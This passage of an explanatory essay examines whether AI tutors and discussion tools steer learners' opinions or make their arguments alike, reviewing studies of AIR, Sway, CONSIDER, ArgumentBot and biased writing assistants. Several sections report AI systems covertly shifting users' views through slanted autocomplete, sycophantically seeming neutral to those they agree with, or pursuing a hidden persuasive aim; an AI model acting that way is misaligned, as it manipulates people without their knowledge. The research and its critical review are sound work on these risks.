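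AIR had clearer benefits for the discussions themselves. AIR groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than video groups on an index of discussion quality, based on things like justifying claims and seeking agreement, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had written alone. The model that ran AIR also scored the discussions, but its scores correlated fairly well with people's on a sample of messages (r = 0.70). Before the discussion, AIR users also reported slightly more empathy than solo writers did for people on the other side. A tutor could therefore be worth using for its effect on how pupils argue, even if it also changes some of their opinions.

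### Does feeling in control rule out steering?

In the Stanford experiments, participants felt equally in charge of their own views whether the AI had questioned their arguments or corrected their grammar. Enríquez takes this as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. Most users of AIR also thought that it had stayed neutral and that they had controlled the direction of the conversation.

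These ratings are worth collecting, because a tutor that made learners feel pressured would be doing something wrong. But they don't show that nobody was steered. A tutor steers a learner, in the sense used here, if its choices set the direction in which she moves. To tell whether this happened, she would need to know what else the tutor could have asked and what she would have concluded in response, and she can observe neither.

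People can also feel that an opinion is their own when it isn't. In a Swedish experiment from 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a paper form, then used a trick clipboard to reverse the meaning of two of them. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many gave reasons for the opposite of their original answers.

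Self-persuasion makes the problem worse for a tutor that relies on questions. When a tutor tells a pupil that free buses cost too much, she knows where the idea came from. If it asks who would pay and she works out that they cost too much, the idea is partly hers, and she will probably feel more responsible for it. We should expect a high rating for autonomy whether the tutor taught her well or chose every question to lead her to that answer.

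Learners may also misjudge neutrality because people tend to see chatbots that agree with them as unbiased, as Rathje and colleagues found. Enríquez and colleagues warn that this blind spot is especially harmful in deliberation. A learner who keeps getting easy questions may not suspect that anything is wrong.

### How many questions does each side get?

A tutor can steer a class even with fair questions, by asking one side more of them. Suppose half the class supports free buses and rates them 7 out of 10, while the other half opposes them and rates them 3. Suppose also that each critical question moves a learner 0.2 points towards the other side, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

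| | Supporters | Opponents | Class mean | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Four questions to each supporter, two to each opponent | 6.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Three questions to each learner | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

When the tutor asks supporters four questions and opponents two, the class mean falls by 0.2 points, a slight push against free buses. When it asks each group three, the mean stays the same. In both cases, the gap between the groups shrinks by 1.2 points. The shift in the mean depends on the difference between the two groups' question counts, and the narrowing of the gap depends on their total. An even-handed tutor would therefore still bring learners' views closer together, and would do so more if it asked more questions.

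Real questions would not all have the same effect. "Who would pay for the lost fares?" might change a supporter's view a lot, while "Can you say more about that?" might not change it at all. A tutor could therefore ask each side three questions and still favour one side. A fourth objection might also have less effect than the first, or make the learner hold her view more firmly. AIR's instructions forbid a series of objections for this reason.

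Asking every learner the same number of questions can also move the class mean if one group is larger than the other. In a class with 24 supporters and 8 opponents, the mean starts at 6. After the tutor asks each learner three questions, it falls to 5.7, because three times as many learners have moved down as up. To keep the mean at 6, the tutor would have to ask each opponent three times as many critical questions as each supporter, which would be unfair to the learners who hold the less popular view.

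## Do learners who share an AI tutor come to think alike?

A tutor can treat all learners fairly and still make their conclusions, arguments or wording more alike. Any one of these can converge while the others stay varied.

### Same reasons, opposite conclusions

Suppose four pupils write about free buses, first alone and then with a tutor that suggests the same points to everyone. Their stances, on a scale from 0 to 10, do not change.

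| Pupil | Stance | Considerations when writing alone | Considerations with the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 8 | Poorer families, air quality, isolated older people | Cost, traffic, poorer families |
| Ben | 7 | Traffic, tourism, faster boarding | Cost, traffic, poorer families |
| Chloe | 3 | Cost, crowding, rural taxpayers | Cost, traffic, poorer families |
| Dev | 2 | Cost, drivers' safety, people walking less | Cost, traffic, poorer families |

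The pupils raise 11 different considerations when they write alone and three when they write with the tutor. They still disagree about free buses, and a scale measuring their stance would show no change. Amina and Ben argue that free buses would cut traffic and help poorer families at a reasonable cost, while Chloe and Dev argue that traffic would barely change, that poorer families need more frequent buses, and that the cost is too high.

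Each essay may be better than before, since Amina and Ben had both ignored cost, an omission a good teacher would have pointed out. But when the class discusses the question, nobody mentions isolated older people or crowding, though these considerations may be as good as the ones that remain. The pupils therefore have less to learn from each other.

Using the same chatbot doesn't reliably bring people to the same conclusion. In DeliberationBench, the spread of opinion rose slightly after people discussed policies with chatbots. Groups that prepared with AIR drew closer together during discussion, but so did groups that hadn't used it. There is more consistent evidence that AI narrows the range of people's arguments and wording.

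### Why pupils get the same suggestions

Language models tend to give similar answers to similar prompts, and pupils with the same essay title will often ask for help in similar ways. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier studies of homogenization. In a 2024 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model had suggested similar ones to different people. Moon and colleagues analysed 2,200 college admissions essays in 2025 and found that each additional human-written essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

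A tutor may also give everyone the same kind of advice. In 90% of GPT-4o's dialogues with simulated students in the pilot study for LFTutor by Shi and colleagues, its only strategy was to suggest considering the broader context and balanced perspectives. Pupils who followed this advice might all add a similar "on the other hand" paragraph and soften their conclusions, whatever was wrong with their arguments. In 35% of the dialogues, the tutor also strayed from the fallacy, for example by proposing solutions to the political issue. If real pupils got the same proposals, their essays could converge on those too.

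### Suggestions that arrive mid-essay

The timing of a suggestion may matter as much as its content. Most of the evidence comes from autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a person's text, rather than from tutors. For an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side.

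People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people without an assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. People who finished quickly were influenced more, but the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the post, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without one.

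The model is now very old, but later experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar results. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, which *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes in more detail. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text.

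Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The list changed opinions less than autocomplete did, so new information can't fully explain autocomplete's effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the difference to autocomplete leading people to put the AI's points into their own writing. This resembles the self-persuasion that Janis and King found in students who argued for a position they didn't hold.

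The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People's opinions, which the researchers had measured weeks earlier, again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Warnings did reduce persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, perhaps because people can more easily resist a chatbot that argues openly than one that finishes their sentences.

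These experiments measured shifts in opinion rather than loss of variety. If every pupil in a class moved half a point in the same direction, the class would be as divided as before. The assistants were also deliberately instructed to be slanted, so an assistant without such instructions would probably have smaller effects.

### How a suggestion sets the topic

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a slanted AI assistant, then interviewed them as they watched a replay of the session. The assistant offered text whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. One participant said the AI was faster because "it would have taken me time to think of something". Writers began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. They still felt in control, since they could reject or edit anything.

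Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic. Two participants who disagreed with a suggestion argued against it. They kept their own conclusions but wrote about a subject the AI had introduced, much as Chloe and Dev ended up arguing about traffic.

Bhat and colleagues then reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their study is not a replication. They sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness and access to news. The odds that a topic appeared in a post were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. Counting only the text that writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

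Some of this link probably reflects writers' influence on the assistant. It was continuing each writer's text, so someone who had already mentioned addiction would have received more suggestions about it. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence that the assistant influenced what people wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch with friends and family. People without an assistant covered a broader range of topics than either group. Each assistant had instructions to argue for one side, so a balanced assistant might narrow the range less.

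A reasoning tutor such as Maike doesn't complete pupils' sentences. But a pupil who hasn't yet thought about the question and asks the tutor what to consider would also start by judging someone else's ideas.

### Sounding alike and more extreme

AI can also make people's opinions look different from what they are. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

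A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 rated qualities. Confidence ratings, for example, converged because AI raised the scores of writers who sounded unsure on their own by about 18 points, but raised those of writers who already sounded confident by fewer than three.

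The experiment measured readers' impressions, so we can't infer that the writers' beliefs changed. Even so, a teacher who read thirty essays revised this way might think her pupils held stronger views than they did, and a hesitant pupil might not realize that her classmates were unsure too.

The changes were smaller when the model started from the writer's full paragraph. Across 20 of the ratings, the average change was about 5 or 6 points, compared with 10.5 when the model had only the writer's agreement score. A tutor that comments on a draft without rewriting it should distort a pupil's opinion even less, although Röttger and colleagues didn't test this.

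### Measuring variety across essays

To measure variety in arguments, researchers have to compare essays with one another. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) compared essays by 247 online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each worker wrote an argumentative essay and a creative essay on questions such as what students should learn at school, spending about five minutes on each. Some wrote alone, some had one assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6) that gave comments of up to 50 words, and others had both models, each with its own role. For argumentative essays, one model focused on counterarguments and persuasiveness and the other on logic and evidence.

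Another model extracted three to five key points from each essay. The researchers then calculated a score for how similar in meaning these points were across essays on the same question. A higher score means less variety.

| | Similarity of key points | Gain in essay quality (on a 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 | 0.23 |

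People who wrote with one assistant produced better essays than people who wrote alone, but their essays were significantly more alike (p = 0.033). Essays written with two assistants were about as varied as the unassisted ones. But the difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), and it could be due to using two models or to giving them different roles. More people also felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants.

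This is the closest of these experiments to tutoring, because the assistants commented on people's own essays. Similarity rose by only 0.013, and it's hard to say how noticeable that would be to a teacher. People also had only five minutes to write, which may have left the assistants little time to influence the essays. After weeks with a tutor, a pupil might write essays much more like her classmates', or she might learn to think of more points by herself.

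Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 real students' essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college, using three different prompts. No students used AI in the study. Another model scored the results on several qualities, and the researchers compared how widely the scores varied.

The variance in cohesion scores, which measure how well the parts of an essay connect, fell by 68 to 78%. With a simple request to improve the essay, the average score of the least cohesive third rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 5, while that of the most cohesive third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. Few teachers would regret this, since mostly it was badly organized essays becoming well organized.

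Prompts to improve the essay or rewrite it in the model's own way roughly halved the variance in argument depth, but a prompt for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs raised it by 89%. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not built into it.

Their measure can't fully support that conclusion, because essays with different scores can still contain the same arguments. If the model had added the same objection about cost to every essay on car-free cities, some essays might have answered it well and others badly. The depth scores would then vary more, even though the essays' arguments had become more similar. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of key points is a better test of whether a class's arguments are becoming more alike.

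### A bot that adds missing arguments

AI can also widen a discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested ArgumentBot in two preregistered experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with a list of arguments that the researchers had compiled from 66 experts' answers. The bot then picked a missing argument at random and introduced it with "Have you considered…?"

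In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 to 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled it, compared with 15.4 in groups without it. The bot worked best when it appeared as a moderator. Saying that it was an AI made no significant difference.

The count included arguments that participants took up from the bot. The bot offered three arguments and the totals rose by at most two, so participants may simply have been responding to some of its suggestions. This would still be useful in a classroom, where pupils need to deal with arguments they haven't thought of. But there is no sign that the bot taught people to find missing arguments themselves.

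In the second experiment, participants rated the discussion as less representative of different views under three of the bot's four labels, and felt they had less opportunity to contribute. Pupils might also resent a tutor that kept interrupting, even with good points.

The experiments also measured variety within each group rather than between groups. Suppose ten classes discuss free buses, and the same bot makes sure each one covers the same 15 arguments. Each discussion could become broader while the classes became more alike. ArgumentBot chooses missing arguments at random, which should reduce this problem, but all its suggestions still come from one list.

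### Students who turn suggestions down

Learners don't have to accept what AI offers. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2027) covers three years of a first-year computing course in which students wrote short essays on subjects such as job losses and AI in hiring. It draws on 1,894 survey responses collected between 2024 and 2026. Students could use any AI tool, and most chose ChatGPT.

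In 2026, the course required students to write a complete draft before using AI. The draft had to consider at least two groups affected by the issue and include a counterargument. Students could then ask AI to refine the draft, but had to reject any suggestion that changed their argument. Among those who used AI, 81% said they had rejected or modified suggestions for the first essay, and 84% for the second. The most common reason was to protect their own ideas or meaning. "My opinion is much better than AI's," one wrote. Others objected to a robotic style, factual mistakes or invented references.

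These figures are much higher than the 23% of AI paragraphs that writers edited in Röttger and colleagues' study, but the two aren't directly comparable because the students reported their own behaviour, described whole essays, and were taking a course that told them to reject some suggestions. Markers also found evidence that students had engaged critically with AI in about four-fifths of the essays, though nobody tested whether different markers would have agreed.

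In Shakil and colleagues' study, 91% of AI users in 2026 sought help with grammar and style on the first essay, while only 15% used AI for brainstorming, down from 47% the year before. The students may therefore have kept their own arguments while their wording became more alike, but the researchers didn't measure how similar the essays were.

### Missing from the essay or from the class?

The students in this course finished a draft before AI made any suggestions, whereas people using autocomplete got suggestions while they were still working out what to say. That difference is a good reason for a tutor to let the learner speak first, but the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies randomly assigned people to hear from AI before or after drafting and then compared the variety of their arguments.

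Speaking first may not be enough to protect pupils' ideas, either. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers had already written their own paragraphs, and most still preferred the AI's. Pupils will probably keep more of their own ideas if the tutor comments on their drafts than if it offers polished replacements.

Essays will also tend to converge if the tutor suggests the most typical considerations, but they may become more varied if it suggests ones the class has missed. A tutor that reads one essay at a time can't tell which those are. It would suggest cost to Amina because her essay leaves it out, even though Chloe and Dev have already written about it. ArgumentBot could avoid such repetition because it read the whole group's conversation.

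A tutor that could see every essay might instead ask Amina about taxi drivers, whom nobody in the class has mentioned. That would add more to the discussion, but her essay has a greater need for a paragraph on cost. If the tutor had time for only one suggestion, it would have to choose between improving her essay and widening the range of ideas in the class.

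## Which tutor designs leave the conclusion to the learner?

A tutor's choice of arguments, facts and questions can steer a learner, so one way to leave the conclusion to her is to limit what the tutor may contribute. In the most limited design, the AI only rewords what people write to each other. Other designs let it chair a conversation between two learners, argue openly against a learner's view, or question a learner one-on-one under rules meant to keep it fair.

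Carlson (2026), in *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?*, rates private coaching as the lowest-risk role for AI, mediating between people as moderate-risk, and arguing with students as the highest-risk, because an AI that argues can change what students believe. But Carlson's coach works within exercises that educators have designed. A tutor that discusses a pupil's own essay on free buses has much more freedom, so the low rating doesn't apply to it.

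### Rewording what people say

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested the most limited role on 1,574 Americans in October 2022. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't for online chats. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant. At every other turn, it offered three rewordings of the message she was about to send. One restated her partner's point, one acknowledged that people can reasonably hold other views, and one was more polite. She could send any of them, edit them, or keep her own words.

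People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners benefited most. They rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect political opponents and hear them out, and about 6 points higher if the chat lasted long enough for four suggestions. People who had the assistant didn't find the conversation any better, but they also scored higher on reciprocity.

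Views on gun policy shifted slightly after these conversations, and Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant added to the shift. The comparison is good because both groups talked to an opponent and differed only in the rewording. However, none of the benefits were detectable nearly three months later.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that the rewordings left people's arguments unchanged. The researchers sorted the messages by topic and found the same mix before and after rewording. But the accepted versions contained more hedges and expressions of agreement than the originals. Hedging can weaken a claim without changing its topic, as when "Background checks save lives" becomes "I think background checks might save lives."

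GPT-3 is now very old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. The closest later study is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), in which 711 Americans discussed politics in small groups, some with AI message suggestions and some without. Its main finding is about whether people separate into like-minded groups, not what they conclude.

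Newer work on AI writing gives more reason to doubt that rewording is neutral. Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes writers seem more extreme than they are, and they tested ways to prevent this. Writers who were warned about the effect edited the AI's text no more often and liked it just as much. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. Distortion fell when the researchers generated several drafts and used a specially trained reward model to pick a less distorted one, but writers were then less willing to accept the result.

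*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made political discussions online less hostile but more polarized, because replies more closely matched the politics of the posts they answered. A teacher who saw only that her pupils had become more polite could miss a similar increase in polarization.

Rewording has a more basic limitation for teaching. A politer version of the bus essay would still leave out the cost of the scheme, and a tool that may only reword can't point out the omission.

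### How Sway pairs students who disagree

Sway, the platform that Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the AI more to do but leaves most of the arguing to students. A discussion has five steps:

1. The instructor enters some statements, and students mark how far they agree with each.
2. Sway pairs each student with a classmate who disagrees, if it can. If two students who agree have to be paired, it picks one at random to play devil's advocate.
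3. The pair chat by text with an AI called Guide, which asks hard questions, points out unstated assumptions and answers questions of fact. According to Dreger (2025), in *This game-changing AI tool helps students learn constructive disagreement*, it also makes sure both students get a fair share of the conversation.
4. If a student's message is snide or dismissive, Sway offers her a more constructive wording. She can refuse, but then Guide steps in. Sway blocks slurs and personal attacks altogether.
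5. Each student takes a short quiz on the discussion. The instructor sees the scores and an anonymized summary, but can't read the chat.

The quiz suits a reasoning tutor because it tests whether students understood each other's arguments. A student can get full marks without changing her stance.

Guide also helps learners who are arguing against their own view, which is probably wise. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people given that task gained more from a chatbot that discussed the issue collaboratively than from one that debated them. The gap between their feelings about the two sides narrowed by an extra 0.26 standard deviations.

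### What the developers' figures can show

Heterodox Academy, which helped develop Sway, reports in its leaflet *Sway* that more than 11,000 students have used it. The leaflet's main results come from over 10,000 pairs of ratings, taken before and after conversations on 1,630 topics. Of the students who started at either end of the scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view, compared with 51.5% on polarizing issues such as abortion and immigration. The share of students at the extremes fell by 23%.

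The 56% and the 23% can both be true if other students moved to the extremes. If the 23% is a relative fall and both figures describe the same students, then for every 100 who started at an extreme, 56 left and about 33 others moved to one.

The smaller figure is the better evidence. Some of the 56% would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. But if inconsistent answers were the only cause, about as many students would have moved to the extremes as left them, and the share there would have stayed about the same. Something else seems to have moved students towards the middle, but it may not have been Guide.

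Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that partners' opinions end up about 1.5 points closer on a seven-point scale. This average probably overstates the effect, because Sway pairs students whose first ratings are far apart. If a student clicked 7 when she would usually say 6, her second rating would tend to be closer to 6, which would narrow the gap even if her opinion hadn't changed.

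The average also doesn't show who moved. Suppose a supporter of free buses starts at 6 and an opponent at 2. They finish 1.5 points closer if each moves 0.75 points, or if the supporter moves to 4.5 and the opponent stays put. If supporters consistently moved further than opponents, Guide might be favouring opponents, or the opponents might have better arguments.

About 45% of students say they changed their minds about something, close to the 44% in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, where people talked only to a chatbot. The two studies involved different people and topics, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to credit the whole 45% to Sway's design.

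Of more than 3,500 students, 87% agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect, and 3% disagreed. *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin* (Jones, 2026) reports that students at Bowdoin College in Maine judged it similarly. But learners are poor judges of fairness, because people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased.

In a stronger test, the developers showed real transcripts to more than 600 Americans of varied politics, who perceived no bias towards either side. The raters did notice when the developers deliberately added bias, which suggests they were paying attention. But the test's value depends on how obvious the added bias was. A reader is also unlikely to detect a bias that appears only across many conversations, such as asking supporters one more question than opponents.

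### What would happen without Guide?

None of these figures has a comparison group, so they can't separate Guide's influence from the students' influence on each other. Researchers could separate the two with a simple experiment that randomly assigns some pairs to chat with Guide and others to chat without it, and has a third group just rate the topic twice.

In an invented example, 56% of students with extreme views moderate them after talking to a classmate with Guide, 50% after talking without it, and 35% after only rating the topic again. Of the 56 percentage points, 35 would have occurred without discussion, 15 would come from talking to a classmate, and 6 would come from Guide. The existing evidence doesn't show whether the real figures would follow this pattern.

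Some evidence suggests that classmates matter most. In an experiment with AIR, a chatbot that prepared people for group discussions, participants who had watched an unrelated video changed their views considerably once they began talking to each other without AI.

Carlson describes contrary evidence. In experiments with nearly 6,000 people in the UK, groups that only exchanged opinions didn't move closer to agreement. When the Habermas Machine drafted and revised a shared statement for them, the proportion of groups that agreed unanimously almost doubled. But the participants never talked to each other directly, so the result is weak evidence about two students in a chat.

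A small effect of Guide on students' opinions would be reassuring, because it would mean that they were mostly responding to each other's reasons. A large effect might mean that Guide helped students notice good objections, or that it rewarded them for sounding reasonable.

The experiment should also measure reasoning, since improving it is Guide's main purpose. Researchers could have students write about a new topic afterwards, without AI, and compare the groups. In an early Sway pilot with 120 people, which Carlson calls preliminary, participants felt better able to understand someone they disagreed with, but this doesn't show that their understanding improved.

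Comparison groups of this kind are practical, since Vuk and colleagues included groups without a bot when they tested ArgumentBot.

### Sway's critics

The developers' post introducing Sway drew objections from other philosophers. One commenter, Nick, argued that typing to a classmate protects students from everything that makes disagreement hard in person, and that people, not machines, should lead such discussions. Cullen replied that much of students' lives and future work happens in writing, and that human help is scarce. The last time he taught his discussion course, assistants and graders cost about $40,000, and hundreds of students were still on the waiting list. Cullen and DiBella expect the skills to carry over to other settings and plan to test this.

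Cullen's reply about cost is convincing for large classes, where the alternative to Guide is often no discussion, but less convincing for a seminar of twelve. Another commenter, Noah Gordon, doubted that people who can disagree well will stop avoiding difficult subjects, and the published figures don't show whether he is right.

People at Columbia University, which was testing Sway in 2025, raised a different kind of objection. *Columbia tries using AI to cool off student tensions* (Field, 2025) quotes Joseph Howley, a classicist there, who complained that universities treat dissent as a problem to solve instead of something to value. An anonymous source at Columbia feared that Sway would ignore history and power and "just be about making people feel better". If so, a balanced chat about sending weapons to Israel could still steer students by presenting the subject as a difference of opinion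 between two classmates.

Field also raises the problem of settled questions. In early studies, the developers had people discuss whether the 2020 American presidential election was stolen. It wasn't, so a student who became less certain of that had moved in the wrong direction. DiBella accepts that a change of mind is not in itself a sign of success, because it may be "in the direction of falsity". He says the aim is to make students' opinions more "malleable".

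This is a reasonable answer, but it undermines the 56% figure, which counts all moderation as progress. The developers could fix this by reporting settled and contested topics separately, and by counting how many students moved towards the right answer on the settled ones.

Carlson also warns that a mediator that treats every position as an equally good starting point will make an unsupported claim look respectable. Guide can supply facts, but Carlson points out that an AI may get facts wrong on controversial subjects. An error from Guide could do more damage than one from a classmate, because both students may treat Guide as the referee.

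### Arguing the other side openly

CONSIDER, the prototype by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, is designed to take a side. A student who supports legal abortion, for example, first chooses the topic and narrows it to a specific question, which might be whether the law should allow abortion after twelve weeks. An AI agent then asks what she believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which she can correct before going on.

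A second agent uses her summary to write a profile of an opponent, including their core values, the points they won't compromise on, and their main reason for rejecting her view. A third agent plays this opponent and argues with her. Other agents then analyse the conversation and show her where she and the opponent agreed, which moral values came up most, and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

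The separate profile is the most important safeguard. It gives the chatbot a stable position to defend, whereas a chatbot that made up its opposing view as it went along could drift towards the learner's view or just contradict whatever she had said last. LFTutor also holds its position, but it does so because it has classified the learner's text as fallacious. CONSIDER's opponent is playing a role, so the learner has no reason to take its firmness as a judgment of her view.

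The third agent also tries to identify what the two sides disagree about. They may disagree about whether a twelve-week limit would reduce the number of abortions, which is a question of fact, or about whether a fetus at twelve weeks has a right to life, which is mainly a question of values. A student who learns that she and her opponent differ only on the second question knows that more statistics won't settle the argument.

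Some of the other safeguards look weak. Having the student confirm the summary is meant to keep the AI from misstating her view. But people in the study by Röttger and colleagues routinely approved AI text that made them seem more extreme than they were, so she may approve a slightly inaccurate summary. The whole system consists of instructions to Llama 3, now an old model, and it can't look anything up. Its instructions are to explore a user's evidence without necessarily disputing it, so a false claim could go unchallenged.

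Hohnen-Ford and colleagues add that the model's biases may limit the kinds of opponent it can invent. This matters because CONSIDER shows the student only one opponent. Religious conservatives and secular philosophers who oppose abortion, for example, make very different arguments. A student who defeats a weak version of one of these arguments could end up more certain than she should be.

CONSIDER has no outcome data yet. The best available guide is the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which people defended their own view against a chatbot that took the other side. Afterwards they reported understanding the other side much better than people who had written an essay defending their own view, by 0.74 standard deviations. But their support for democratic norms fell by 0.35 standard deviations relative to the essay writers. Both comparisons are rough because only 58 people wrote essays,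 and some of them argued against their own view.

People may also not enjoy arguing with a tutor that disagrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot played a member of the participant's own political group or of the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The discussion was best when the chatbot played an opponent who disagreed, with participants responding to its points and developing their own. But these conversations left participants less satisfied and less willing to discuss politics with that group again. A tutor that drew excellent arguments from pupils but put them off arguing would not be a success.

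A tutor that openly argues the opposing side is most useful to a learner who already has a view and wants to test it. An undecided learner would hear only one side. For her, the tutor could argue each side in turn and tell her that it was doing so.

### Four rules for a tutor on its own

Most pupils will use a tutor alone, with no classmate to argue the other side. Four rules could help the tutor leave the conclusion to the pupil. The table shows the closest thing to a test that each rule has had.

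| Rule | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The learner writes down her view and reasons first | Shakil and colleagues' computing course required a full draft before AI use | Most AI users said they rejected or changed some suggestions |
| Critical questions are equally hard for both sides | AIR had instructions to stay neutral, but nobody checked whether its questions matched | AIR users moved no further in total than others |
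| The tutor corrects facts but gives no verdict on contested questions | Hess and McAvoy compared human teachers who did and didn't share their views | Classes showed no sign of moving towards the teacher's view |
| The learner can read the rules | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a persuasive chatbot's instructions | The chatbot's effect fell by half |

Only the last of these results comes from an experiment that tested a rule in isolation, and the chatbot in that experiment had a hidden aim to reveal. A fair tutor has no such aim, so publishing its rules might not change how much it shifts people's views. No study appears to have tested the four rules together.

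A drawback of the first rule is that people find it harder to change their minds once they have taken a position. The tutor can reduce this by keeping the first answer private and accepting "I don't know yet". It should ask for reasons as well as a number, since a learner who has written down her own reasons will more easily notice when the tutor's have replaced them.

When learners state a view, they also give a sycophantic model something to agree with. One remedy is to write the critical questions in pairs, one for each side, before any learner uses the tutor. The model then can't weaken the questions to please a learner, and teachers who disagree about the topic can check that each pair is fair. Prewritten questions will fit individual essays less well, so the tutor would need some freedom to adapt them.

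Adding these four rules to a prompt also doesn't guarantee that the tutor will follow them. An instruction to preserve a writer's stance failed in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, and LFTutor needed a separate check to make its replies follow the chosen strategy.

### A short session on free buses

Suppose the pupil with the bus essay uses a tutor that does follow the rules. It first tells her that, under these rules, it will ask both sides equally hard questions, correct factual mistakes, and not say who is right. She rates her support for free buses at 7 out of 10 and gives two reasons: they would help poorer families, and they would cost the city nothing because the buses run anyway.

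The tutor corrects the second reason. It tells her that the buses do run anyway, but the city would lose the fares that passengers now pay. It then asks who should make up the difference. She suggests drivers, through higher parking charges, since cars cause the congestion. The tutor asks, "If the charges work and fewer people drive, what happens to the money?" She hadn't thought of that, and decides that the charges could pay for only part of the scheme.

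The learner asks whether this means free buses are a bad idea. The tutor replies that informed people disagree and asks which of her reasons now seems strongest. She keeps the point about poorer families, replaces the claim that the scheme costs nothing with a paragraph on parking charges, and lowers her rating to 6.

An opponent who wants to keep fares and spend the money on more frequent buses would get two similar questions. The tutor might ask who would still be unable to afford the bus, and then what would happen to the money if fares put passengers off. As with the supporter, the tutor is asking who the proposal would hurt and whether it could undermine itself.

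### When a correction favours a side

The questions in this session are balanced, but the correction favours opponents of free buses. It removes one of the pupil's reasons for supporting the policy and gives opponents a point. Staying silent would have favoured supporters by leaving her with a false reason. Neither option is neutral, so the tutor should correct the error.

The tutor still has to decide how much to say about the cost. Free buses would also save the city some money, because it would need fewer ticket machines and inspectors. Mentioning these savings would weaken the objection to the learner's case, but leaving them out would make the scheme look more expensive than it is. A fair tutor would give the same full account to a supporter who thinks free buses cost nothing and to an opponent who exaggerates the cost.

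The tutor also can't treat both sides fairly by correcting each equally often. Suppose a class has ten supporters and ten opponents of free buses. Six supporters write that free buses cost nothing to run, and two opponents write that no country has ever made public transport free, although Luxembourg did so in 2020. The tutor should correct all eight students. To equalize the numbers, it would have to ignore four mistakes or invent some.

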